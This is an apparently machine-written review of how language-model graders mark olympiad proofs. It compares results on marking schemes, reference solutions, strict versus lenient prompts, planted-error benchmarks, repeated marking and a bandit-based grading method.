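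The inequality fails when some $a_i$ is larger than 1 in absolute value. For example, $2X_1$ can only be −2, 0 or 2. The probability of 1 is therefore zero, while 0 and 2 both have positive probability (for $p$ strictly between 0 and 1/2), so the square of the probability of 1 is smaller than the product of the probabilities of 0 and 2. o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point when it had both documents, but without them it judged the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

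This is a weak example of a grader needing to know the solution, because the counterexample takes one line and anyone who tries $a_1 = 2$ will find it. I suspect the documents helped because o3's proof didn't match the expected steps, which led the grader to check the step o3 used instead more closely. o3 was also grading its own proof, and may have accepted the false inequality for the same reason it wrote it.

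This case is fairly typical of the largest disagreements. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two marks differed most, always by at least 4 points, and found that 80% were polished but contained a fundamental logical error.

More recent evidence on the grader's ability is indirect. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave graders a reference but no problem-specific scheme, and had them mark 200 of the human-marked proofs that Luong and colleagues had collected. The cheap open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human markers on pass or fail for 87.5% of the proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 87.5% slightly overstates GPT-OSS-120B's performance, since it averaged 85.1% over four runs. A grader that failed every proof would agree with the human markers 71.5% of the time.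 Grayzel contrasts these results with a study by Naik and colleagues, in which graders had no reference and cheap models trailed the best ones by about 10%, and suggests that a reference leaves the grader less to work out for itself.

That is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than the reference, and neither tested the same graders with and without it. The expensive models were also still better at ranking the proofs, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human marks, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones. A reference may be enough for a cheap grader to match an expensive one on pass or fail, but not on partial credit.

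Outside mathematics, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared 11 models as judges of general writing tasks and found that smaller, less capable ones gained more from a reference. The ProofBench results mostly fit this pattern. The reference alone cut the MAE by 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3-235B, and by 0.20 to 0.41 for o3, GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, with a reduction of 0.11.

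All eight ProofBench graders date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become far better at solving olympiad problems. If o3 was lenient because it couldn't solve the problems, current graders should need the marking scheme and reference solution less, at least on problems at this level. They still need them to some extent. Ospanov and colleagues, whose graders include newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, found that hiding the scheme hurts the ordering of marks far more than it increases the size of the errors.

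### Passing or failing a proof

A marking scheme mostly guides partial credit, so it might matter less when the grader only has to pass or fail a proof. The NVIDIA group of Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues tested this on 429 ProofBench proofs and 204 contest proofs, most of them from MathArena. They had each proof judged with and without the scheme, each time taking the majority of five judgments.

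They report precision, the share of grader-passed proofs that human markers also passed, and recall, the share of human-passed proofs that the grader also passed. A lenient grader has low precision and high recall.

| Proofs | Grader | Precision, without → with scheme | Recall, without → with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | Qwen3-30B | 39% → 61% | 91% → 85% |
| ProofBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 74% → 80% | 79% → 80% |
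| MathArena | Qwen3-30B | 23% → 24% | 100% → 100% |
| MathArena | GPT-OSS-120B | 46% → 44% | 99% → 100% |

The group concludes that adding a scheme or a reference proof doesn't significantly improve performance. This understates one of the results. Qwen3-30B's precision on ProofBench rose by more than 20 points, when repeated runs typically varied by one or two. On the MathArena proofs, though, Qwen3-30B passed about three flawed proofs for every correct one, with or without the scheme.

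The two sets differ in too many ways to say why. The MathArena set is harder and has few correct proofs, most of them from Gemini. Whatever the reason, a benefit measured on ProofBench may not carry over to other proofs, even with the same grader and pass/fail prompt.

Studies also conflict on whether a reference proof and marking scheme help a grader pick the best proof from a batch. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used graders to choose one per problem. Their o3 grader chose worst with neither document and best with both. The NVIDIA group used the same 29 problems with different graders and found no benefit from adding the two documents. Qwen3-235B chose worse with them. Neither result deserves much confidence, because one more correct choice changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points and only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof to find.

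The NVIDIA group also trained Qwen3-30B as a judge, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. They gave only some versions a marking scheme during training. On the MathArena proofs, precision was only 40% for the judge that had a scheme in both training and testing, 54% for the judge that never had one, and 60% for the judge that had one only in testing. This may be because a judge that always has a scheme gets less practice at finding errors itself. On ProofBench, however, the judge trained with a scheme had the best balance of precision and recall, so the MathArena result isn't a general rule either.

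The group's most worrying result came from a stronger grader, GPT-5, which judged 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for the two hardest problems they tried from the 2025 USAMO. GPT-5 passed seven of them, and all seven had critical errors. Giving it a correct solution didn't fix this, and neither did taking a majority of five judgments.

One of the seven is for Problem 5, which asks for every positive integer $k$ such that

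$$\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k$$

is divisible by $n+1$ for all positive integers $n$. The answer is every even $k$. To show that even $k$ work, the proof interprets the sum as the number of certain arrays with $n$ rows. It places the rows of an array around a circle with $n+1$ positions, and puts a marker in the position left over. Rotating the circle sorts these arrangements into groups of exactly $n+1$, so the number of arrangements is a multiple of $n+1$. So far this is fine. The proof then claims that arrangements and arrays correspond one to one, which would make the sum a multiple of $n+1$ too.

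The claimed correspondence fails because the marker can go in any of the $n+1$ positions, so each array produces $n+1$ arrangements. The factor of $n+1$ comes entirely from the choice of where to put the marker, and the argument proves nothing about the sum. GPT-5 still passed the proof, on the grounds that the correspondence was clear and the conclusion matched the ground truth.

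## Experiments that change the marking scheme

Removing a marking scheme shows only whether it helps, so some experiments vary the scheme to find out why. Ma and colleagues did this on ProofBench, first rewording the instructions for using the scheme and then replacing the scheme itself. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the seven points.

### Strict, advisory and minimal instructions

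Ma and colleagues tested the advisory prompt, the strict prompt and a minimal prompt on graders given both documents. The minimal prompt says little more than that the scheme is guidance. Each cell below gives the MAE, then Kendall's tau for the ranking of each problem's proofs.

| Grader | Advisory | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 / 0.50 | 1.10 / 0.46 | 1.04 / 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 / 0.48 | 1.27 / 0.44 | 1.36 / 0.44 |
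| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 / 0.53 | 1.23 / 0.48 | 1.42 / 0.47 |

With strict wording, grades fell by about a third of a point. This reduced the error of o4-mini and Gemini, which had been too generous, and increased the error of o3, which had shown almost no bias.

If the strict wording only ever lowered marks, the changes in average mark and MAE show roughly what share of the removed points were undeserved. Removing a point that the human marker didn't award reduces the error by one, and removing a deserved point increases it by one. Gemini's average mark fell by 0.31 and its MAE by 0.11, so about 0.21 of the 0.31 was undeserved credit and 0.10 was deserved. That means roughly two in three of the points Gemini stopped awarding were undeserved. The proportion is similar for o4-mini, but for o3 it is fewer than three in ten.

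Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the graders' ability, but their data fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that strict wording helps a grader that is too generous, regardless of its ability. Testing GPT-5 could distinguish the two explanations, because it is a strong grader that still marked 0.30 points too high with the advisory prompt, but they didn't include it in this test.

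Ranking was also worse with strict wording for all three graders, including the two whose MAE improved. Tau fell by only 0.03 to 0.05, and repeated runs of o3 with the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.02. Ma and colleagues also leave out any problem where ties make tau undefined, so the averages may cover slightly different problems. The agreement among the three graders is therefore only weak evidence that strict wording harms ranking.

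If the effect is real, strictness may not be the cause. The advisory prompt is much longer than the strict one and includes rules about when to credit a claim and how to avoid counting the same step twice. The minimal prompt drops most of this detail without requiring strict obedience, and o4-mini and Gemini ranked proofs about as badly with it as with the strict prompt. These two models may have done worse because they had less guidance. That explanation doesn't fit o3, which ranked proofs equally well with the advisory and minimal prompts.

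Qu and colleagues' result for GPT-OSS-20B suggests the opposite. Strict wording reduced the model's error. Their measure of error is unaffected by how generous a grader is to a problem's proofs overall, so the relative marks of different proofs of the same problem must have improved.

Strict wording can also make grading too severe. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six newer models mark 28 students' answers to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. Their original prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and early results were too harsh. They added a liberal prompt, which told the models to give credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, without changing the rubrics. The average error per question fell for all six models, by 0.33 to 0.60 points.

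Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so an improvement isn't surprising and doesn't show that liberal wording is better in general. Here too, a smaller error didn't guarantee a better ranking of students. With the liberal prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, both correlations are imprecise.

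The choice of word in a grading prompt can matter a great deal for small models. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, compared prompts labelled neutral, strict, lenient, rigorous and exacting. The open-weight model GLM-4-32B had an average error of 2.85 with the neutral prompt, 2.74 with the rigorous one and 9.66 with the strict one. Almost all of the error with the strict prompt came from marks that were too low, though a person would probably treat "strict" and "rigorous" as near synonyms. These weren't proof-marking tasks, but the results are a good reason to test a prompt on marked examples before trusting it.

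### A different scheme from the one the human markers used

Part of a marking scheme's benefit in ProofBench comes from using the human markers' point values, and replacing the scheme gives a rough idea of how large that part is.

Ma and colleagues gave o3 two new sets of marking schemes and kept the human marks, reference solutions and advisory instructions unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one set and o3 wrote the other, both using the original scheme-writing prompt.

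| What o3 received | MAE | Bias | Within one point | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Reference and new o3 scheme | 1.20 | +0.02 | 70.4% | 0.46 |
| Reference and new Gemini scheme | 1.16 | +0.22 | 70.0% | 0.52 |
| Reference and original scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% | 0.50 |

The original scheme reduces the mean absolute error by 0.37 compared with the reference solution alone. The new Gemini schemes reduce it by 0.17, or 48% of that gain, and the new o3 schemes by 0.13, or 37%. So between half and nearly two-thirds of the benefit depends on using the same scheme as the human markers.

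Replacing the original marking schemes with the new Gemini ones lowers o3's accuracy by almost 0.2 points, even though the two sets should be about equally good on average. Ma and colleagues label the originals "human" in their results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both sets from the same prompt.

A problem can have several reasonable marking schemes. In the scheme for the 2025 USAMO problem discussed earlier, the pigeonhole step is worth 2 points, but another competent writer could make it worth 1 or 3. Small rules can also change the score. The MathArena team's prompt for writing schemes, printed in *Beyond Benchmarks*, resembles ProofBench's, except that it forbids deductions for proofs that are incomplete but logically sound. Under a scheme with that rule, the contestant who completes the pigeonhole step and separately proves the final lemma would clearly get 5 points, because the scheme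 would not include the disputed cap of 3.

A new scheme changes the points proofs receive more than it changes their ranking. With the new Gemini schemes, o3 ranked proofs at least as well as with the originals. Using the same scheme as the markers may therefore matter little for choosing the best of several proofs, but it matters much more when a grader has to reproduce a particular examiner's marks.

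These percentages are rough. The 95% interval for o3's MAE is about ±0.12, but the comparisons are more reliable than that suggests because every condition uses the same proofs. The 0.04 gap between the two new sets could be noise. The reference-only prompt also has the lenient general scale and different instructions, so the 0.37 isn't purely the effect of a scheme. Measured from o3's MAE of 1.68 with no documents, the reference and a new scheme together keep about 70% of the improvement.

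The experiment also replaced only the grader's scheme. A fuller test would have a second group of people mark the proofs with the new schemes, which would show how much the marks of two careful human groups differ when their schemes differ. ProofBench's figure for agreement between experts doesn't show this, because those experts shared a scheme.

Changing the scheme had much less effect in QEDBench, the set of university-level proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro either the expert rubric the human markers had used or a course-specific rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. On a scale from 0 to 1, its MAE was 0.13 with the expert rubric and 0.14 with the course-specific one. The difference is equivalent to about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.2 in ProofBench.

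Gonzalez and colleagues call this rubric insensitivity and argue that the model's own standard for a correct proof overrides the instructions, which may be part of the explanation. They report that models of every kind failed to enforce the ban on advanced theorems, while human markers took off 0.5 to 0.75 for using one to skip a core derivation, even though their own rubric didn't require the deduction.

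But their two rubrics are more alike than two ProofBench schemes might be. Both concern how rigorous a proof must be, and neither divides a fixed total of points among the steps as a ProofBench scheme does. The human markers also passed about two-thirds of the proofs, whereas most ProofBench proofs are poor. The number of points each step is worth matters less when most proofs are complete or nearly so.

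### Four ways to divide seven points

In October 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues released RefGrader, which writes its own marking scheme from solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the forum solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the proof being marked, and breaks that group's solution into two to five main ideas with smaller steps under each. It then writes the scheme and marks the proof.

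Mahdavi and colleagues tried four kinds of scheme:

- The plain version gives each main idea a whole number of points, with more for harder ideas. A partly completed idea loses credit in half points, roughly in proportion to the steps missing. If an idea is worth 2 points and has four steps, completing three of them earns 1.5.
- The difficulty-weighted version first rates how easily a competent contestant would find each idea, from 1 (would stump almost everyone) to 5 (obvious). An idea rated 1 might get 3 or 4 points, and one rated 4 or 5 usually gets 1.
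- The milestone version gives points for facts that a solution must establish, whatever method it uses. "Apply this inequality to these pairs" becomes "establish a lower bound".
- The hybrid version also uses milestones, but rates the difficulty of each one and weights the points accordingly.

These choices could change a proof's score on the USAMO problem. Its ProofBench scheme gives 1 point for the reduction and 2 each for the pigeonhole step, the two zero coefficients and the final lemma. If a model rated these steps 5, 2, 4 and 3 for ease of discovery, a difficulty-weighted scheme might give them 1, 3, 1 and 2 points. A proof that stopped after the pigeonhole step would then get 4 points instead of 3.

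A milestone scheme might give 4 points for proving that some product of the factors has two zero coefficients in a row, without mentioning the pigeonhole principle. The pigeonhole step would then be only part of a milestone, and a proof that stopped there might get 2 or 3 points. These schemes are invented, but each follows the RefGrader instructions.

Despite their names, the plain and difficulty-weighted versions both give more points to harder ideas, but only the latter has the model rate difficulty explicitly before it allocates the points.

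### What the derived schemes did to the marks

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the four versions on proofs from MathArena and on 90 proofs of IMO shortlist problems. They compared these versions with a grader that marked each proof in a single call without a reference, and with one that was also given a similar reference solution but no marking scheme. Each cell gives MAE, then QWK.

| Grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
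|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 / 0.36 | 1.76 / 0.43 |
| Similar reference, no scheme | 2.27 / 0.42 | 1.58 / 0.55 |
| Plain scheme | 1.49 / 0.67 | 1.26 / 0.70 |
| Difficulty-weighted scheme | 1.33 / 0.72 | 1.19 / 0.72 |
| Milestone scheme | 1.26 / 0.73 | 1.20 / 0.71 |
| Hybrid scheme | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.36 / 0.64 |

On the MathArena proofs, giving the grader a reference solution without a marking scheme hardly changed the mean absolute error (MAE), even though RefGrader had chosen the reference to resemble the proof. The MAE was still higher than if every proof had been given the average human mark, whereas all four versions with a marking scheme did much better than that baseline. On the shortlist proofs, the reference alone improved grading about a third as much as the best scheme did.

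On the MathArena proofs, giving the grader a reference solution raised the rank correlation with human marks from 0.63 to 0.72. With the marking schemes, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.77. So the reference provided much of the improvement in ranking, but MAE fell sharply only with a scheme. This fits the ProofBench result, where a new scheme changed the point values more than the ranking.

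In *RefGrader*, Gemini derived its schemes from forum solutions, while the people who marked the shortlist proofs used four general grades. A shared scheme therefore can't explain the improvement, which makes *RefGrader* better evidence than the main ProofBench experiment that a scheme can help even when the human markers didn't use it.

References seem to matter more in ordinary exams than in proof grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the official answer accounted for nearly all of an exam rubric's effect. Many exam questions have an answer that determines most of the marks. In a proof problem, the conclusion is already given, and one correct proof doesn't show how many marks half of it should earn.

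### Telling some progress from none

Confusion matrices, which are grids with the human marks on one side and the grader's marks on the other, show where the improvement came from. Perfect agreement would put every proof on the diagonal. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the single-call grader very rarely gave marks below 3. No cut-off on its marks could reliably separate proofs with no progress from proofs with some.

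A lenient general scale probably doesn't explain this. The scale in the single-call prompt gives 0 for no progress, 1 for a trace of understanding and 2 for a useful observation or an easy special case. A mark of 3 should require something like a non-obvious lemma with a correct proof. The grader could have given suitable low marks but rarely did, either because it didn't apply the descriptions or because it overestimated what weak proofs had achieved.

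The missing low marks may also explain why the single-call grader did worse on the MathArena proofs. A mark of 3 for a worthless proof is three points too high there, but only two points too high on the shortlist proofs, where the lowest human grade counts as 1.

Adding a reference solution somewhat lowered the marks for worthless proofs. With the derived marking schemes, the marks began to move closer to the human marks, and a cut-off could separate the weakest proofs from the rest with high accuracy. On MathArena, the weakest group included proofs that humans had given either 0 or 1, so the schemes didn't necessarily help distinguish no progress from progress worth one point.

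At the other end of the scale, every version, including the single-call grader, distinguished MathArena proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well. The schemes therefore helped most with incomplete proofs.

### Why the hybrid did worse

The hybrid of the difficulty-weighted and milestone schemes had the highest MAE of the four schemes on both sets of proofs, even though each of those two schemes beat the plain one. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the two ideas conflict. Difficulty belongs to a step in a particular solution, while a milestone should be the same for every method. A lower bound might require a clever trick in one proof and two lines of routine algebra in another, so there may be no single difficulty rating that suits both.

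This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. On the MathArena proofs, the hybrid and plain schemes are practically tied, at 1.50 and 1.49, and the hybrid has a slightly higher QWK. The larger gap is on the shortlist set, which has only 90 proofs. The published errors imply that a typical MAE there has a standard error of about 0.14, and the hybrid is 0.10 behind the plain scheme and 0.17 behind the best one. Testing every scheme on the same proofs makes the comparison more precise than that standard error suggests, but the order of the four could easily change with another 90 proofs.

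### What else changed along with the scheme

The gap between having a derived scheme and having none is much larger, but its cause is less clear because the grading instructions changed too. The grader with only a reference kept nearly the same prompt and general scale as the single-call grader. Graders with a scheme followed a much longer procedure. They had to extract the proof's main steps, look for errors, check for contradictions with the reference, and trace which later claims depended on each error. They were also told to give no credit for effort or for "almost correct" arguments unless the scheme allowed it.

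A derived marking scheme, a longer analysis and stricter rules could each lower the marks of weak proofs, so the fall in MAE from 2.27 to between 1.26 and 1.50 on the MathArena proofs is their combined effect. The experiments don't include a grader that follows the long procedure with a general scale instead of a derived scheme.

Mahdavi and colleagues checked whether the improvement came merely from using more computation. They had each grader mark each shortlist proof several times and averaged the results, which produced a consistent gain only for the difficulty-weighted version. Extra computation alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But averaging can't correct a bias that every run shares, so the improvement could still have come from the stricter instructions.

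Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and marked all 90 shortlist proofs, and in ProofBench it gave its own proofs especially generous marks. Some of the improvement from the schemes and stricter rules may have come from correcting this bias, in which case another grader would improve less.

Averaging marks from different methods worked better than repeating one method. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the marks from the reference-only grader and the plain, difficulty-weighted and milestone versions, the MAE on the shortlist proofs fell to 1.11, from 1.19 for the best single version, and the rank correlation rose to 0.80. The gain in MAE is small for 90 proofs, but it would be expected if some of the error comes from arbitrary choices in each scheme, since averaging would partly cancel those errors.

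## Tests with planted errors of known cost

When a person gives a model-written proof 4 out of 7 and a grader gives it 6, it isn't always clear which flaw the grader missed. Ospanov and colleagues made this easier to trace by taking a correct proof, choosing the mark a flawed version should get, and planting errors that would lower the proof's mark to that level.

### Planting the errors

Their human-made set uses the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with reference solutions and marking schemes from MathArena. Problem 1 is the one about the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$. Its scheme has four checkpoints:

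| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rearrange the formula so that it is easy to bound | 3 |
| Bound it | 2 |
| Choose a large enough $N$, having proved that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits | 1 |

The reference solution counts digits from the right, starting at $i = 0$, and shows that for $i < k$ the digit is

$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i} \bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i} \right\rfloor.$$

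Since $n$ divides both $n^{k-i}$ and $2^{i+1}n$, the remainder in the numerator is a multiple of $n$. It can't be zero, because $n^{k-i}$ is odd and $2^{i+1}n$ is even. So the digit is at least $n/2^i$ rounded down, which is more than $d$ once $n$ exceeds $2^{k-1}(d+1)$. The solution also includes the remark that $n^k < (2n)^k$, so there are no digits beyond the first $k$. Deleting that remark lowers the score from 7 to 6, because a proof without it can't earn the last point under the scheme.

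An error near the start of a proof usually loses more marks, since later steps rely on it. In Problem 6, $n$ people each give a score to every cupcake in a circle. Each person can cut the circle into $n$ groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets at least 1. The expected proof builds a graph linking people to groups of cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone with a different partner. One flawed version, which has a human mark of 0, links people to single cupcakes instead. If no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, the graph has no links and the rest of the argument fails.

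Ospanov and colleagues count 71 planted errors in the finished set of 48 proofs, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors. Two annotators marked every proof independently, then agreed on the final mark that the graders have to match. The number of points a planted error should lose is still not known exactly, because the annotators' initial marks were at least three points apart on 6% of the proofs, or about three of the 48.

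### A larger set made by a model

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 make 200 flawed proofs. The problems come from the 2025 and 2026 USAMO, the 2025 IMO and the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The method, which they call TROJAN, has three steps:

1. The model gets the problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme and a list of how many points the proof should earn at each checkpoint. It may copy the reference where the proof should earn full marks. Elsewhere it plants errors that a student might make. To lose 1 point of 3, it might skip an edge case, and to lose all 3 it might leave out the argument.
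2. Under a different prompt, the same model marks the proof and compares the result with the target.
3. If they differ, the model revises the proof, changing as little as possible, and returns to step 2.

The process stops when the proof passes the check twice in a row, or after five rounds.

Experts then marked 50 of these proofs. Their marks matched the intended ones exactly in 67% of cases and were within one point in 83%, with a QWK of 0.78. The model checks its own work, so it can miss the same mistake twice. The results below come from the human-made set unless stated otherwise.

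### Marks with and without the documents

Fourteen graders marked the 48 proofs both without documents and with the reference solution and marking scheme together. Each marked every proof several times, usually 16. When the most common mark was used as the grade, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was on average 0.06 higher with the documents. Across all methods of combining attempts, the best QWK was 0.53 without the documents and 0.69 with them, the latter from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That is just below 0.70, a rule of thumb for acceptable automated scoring, and below the 0.76 between the two experts.

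The average hides large differences between graders. These figures use each grader's most common mark:

| Grader | QWK, without → with | Bias, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 → 0.65 | −1.08 → +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 → 0.64 | −0.06 → +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.62 | −0.56 → +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 → 0.52 | −0.13 → +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 → 0.48 | −0.25 → +1.35 |
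| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.33 → 0.45 | +1.58 → +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 → 0.30 | −0.31 → +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.42 → 0.28 | −1.00 → +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 → 0.06 | +1.27 → +3.04 |

Surprisingly, the documents made graders more generous here (last column), the opposite of their effect on ProofBench. They raised the average bias from about −0.5 to about +1.5, and ten of the fourteen graders went from too harsh to too lenient. The average error was about two points with or without the documents.

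Ospanov and colleagues' tables of results, and the individual cases they quote, show that graders become less generous without the scheme. Their discussion compares the scheme to a penalty list and wrongly says that graders become more generous without it.

Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning mode off had one of the biggest swings. It marked 3.40 points too low on average without the documents and 1.54 too high with them. On ProofBench, the documents lowered the same model's bias from +1.04 to +0.41. Since the model is the same, the difference probably lies in the proofs. Trojan-Bench proofs are damaged copies of the reference solution, so they contain something resembling almost every step in the scheme. The ProofBench proofs are models' own attempts at the problems, and a missing step is easier to notice when nothing stands in its place.

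### Why a marking scheme can make a grader more lenient

Ospanov and colleagues looked closely at Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5, which they describe as smaller graders, although Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. All three had a higher QWK and a lower MAE without the documents.

Their explanation is that the prompts set different tasks. Without a scheme, the grader gives one mark for the whole proof, so it has to consider how an early error affects the rest. With a scheme, it gives points at each checkpoint, and a weak grader judges each checkpoint separately by looking for familiar features, such as a mention of Hall's theorem. Asking how many of 3 points a step has earned may also lead the grader to make a small deduction when the step deserves nothing.

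GPT-5 mini's marks for the flawed cupcake proof fit this account. Without the documents, the model rejected the graph and everything built on it, and its marks averaged 0.75. With them, it still rejected the graph but gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to it, and its average rose to 5.62. Kimi K2.5's marks for a worthless proof of the same problem rose more, from an average of 0.69 without the documents to 7 in every attempt with them.

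The claim that larger models don't have this problem is less convincing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also took points off a Problem 6 proof for the mistaken graph, then gave full credit for the later steps. Its marks averaged 5.25, while the human mark was 0. When given the documents, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about a point too lenient. Their QWK still rose, so the documents helped them rank the proofs.

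Marking checkpoint by checkpoint can't be the whole cause either. Ospanov and colleagues also tried the IMO-ProofBench prompt, which supplies the same documents but requires a single overall mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7. With this prompt, the bias in one attempt was +2.86 for Kimi K2.5, +1.78 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and +1.97 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with +2.24, +1.35 and +1.73 with the checkpoint prompt.

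### Why marking again doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to mark each proof many times and take the average or the most common mark. This works against random error. Suppose that on each attempt the grader's mark is

$$y + b + e,$$

where $y$ is the human mark, $b$ is an error that the grader makes every time on this proof, and $e$ is a random error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of $m$ attempts is

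$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

With 16 attempts, the random part shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, but $b^2$ stays the same.

One proof of Problem 5, on sums of powers of binomial coefficients, renumbers the terms of a sum and gets the numbering wrong by one, which leaves a gap in the induction. The human mark is 5, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts. The output of one attempt mentioned the error but described it as a slip in transcription. The grading error here has no random part ($b = 2$ and $\sigma = 0$), so more attempts would presumably also give 7.

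This is an extreme case, but Gemini's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. For Gemini, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the most common of 16 marks changed the bias by less than 0.1 points. The attempts were probably more alike than usual, because Ospanov and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to only 0.1. But Grayzel also found stable biases when rerunning graders on a different set of proofs, with a reference solution and no scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked between 0.72 and 0.87 points too low in each rerun, and Google's Gemma-4-31B between 0.34 and 0.46 too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also marked too low on Trojan-Bench, with a bias of −0.69 in a single attempt with both documents, so it seems to be a fairly harsh grader in general.

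Pass/fail votes have a similar problem. If a grader is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 78% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for votes that tend to be wrong together. Under this formula, the majority is right 71% of the time when the correlation between votes is 0.5, so the two extra votes add only about one percentage point.

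Repeated marking helps when a grader's marks vary a lot between attempts. Averaging 16 attempts cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's mean absolute error from 1.54 to 1.23. Repeated marking can also help if the rule for combining attempts counteracts the grader's bias. In Grayzel's tests, GPT-OSS-120B's pass/fail agreement was about 85% for both a typical single run and a majority vote of three runs. Requiring all three runs to pass the proof raised it to 89%. The stricter rule suits GPT-OSS-120B because that model passes too many proofs, but it didn't improve on a majority vote for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is already harsh.

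### Making the grader argue for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to get different arguments from the same model, instead of 16 versions of the same argument. MAB stands for multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best without wasting too many coins. In MABGrader, each possible mark corresponds to a slot machine.

1. The model writes eight separate arguments, one for each mark from 0 to 7. In each, it assumes that the mark is right and defends it as well as it can.
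2. Under another prompt, the same model judges how fair each argument is on a scale from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1.
3. MABGrader spends its remaining judgments on the most promising marks. For each mark $g$, it calculates

$$\bar{r}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\bar{r}_g$ is the average reward so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the model has judged that argument, $t$ is the number of the current round, and $c$ is 0.25. The mark with the highest total gets the next judgment.
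4. After 16 judgments, it chooses the mark that has come out best.

The second term in the formula favours arguments that the model has judged less often. Suppose that after the first eight judgments, the argument for 5 has a reward of 1 and the argument for 7 has 0.75. Their totals are 1.52 and 1.27, so the model judges the argument for 5 again. If its second reward is 0.5, its average falls to 0.75 and its total to 1.13. The total for 7 rises to 1.29, so the model judges that argument next.

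On the Problem 6 proof that Gemini had overmarked, the argument for 0 was that a valid theorem earns nothing when applied to a meaningless graph. The argument for 6 had to claim that the student had silently corrected the definition partway through. MABGrader chose 0. On the Problem 5 proof, the arguments for 5 and 7 both got full reward, and MABGrader chose 5 only because, according to the case study, ties go to the lower mark. (The formal description of the method instead says that it breaks ties at random.)

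The full results on the human-made set, with both documents, are below. Each cell gives QWK, then bias.

| Grader | One attempt | Most common of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 / −0.69 | 0.64 / −0.62 | 0.66 / −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 / +2.24 | 0.28 / +2.15 | 0.35 / +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 / +1.35 | 0.45 / +1.38 | 0.63 / +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 / +1.73 | 0.30 / +1.81 | 0.57 / −0.98 |

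Gemini's result is the most convincing. Its MAE fell from 1.68 with the most common of 16 marks to 1.28 with MABGrader. Its correlation with the human marks rose from 0.52 to 0.63, so MABGrader did more than lower every mark by the same amount. Kimi's bias nearly disappeared too, but its QWK of 0.35 is still poor, so large errors were cancelling out. Qwen went from nearly two points too lenient to one point too harsh. DeepSeek, which wasn't lenient to begin with, gained very little.

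Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for every mark, and the bandit formula mainly reduces the number of judgments needed. Qwen reached a QWK of 0.56 when it judged each argument five times and took the best, which required 40 judgments. MABGrader reached 0.57 with 16 judgments.

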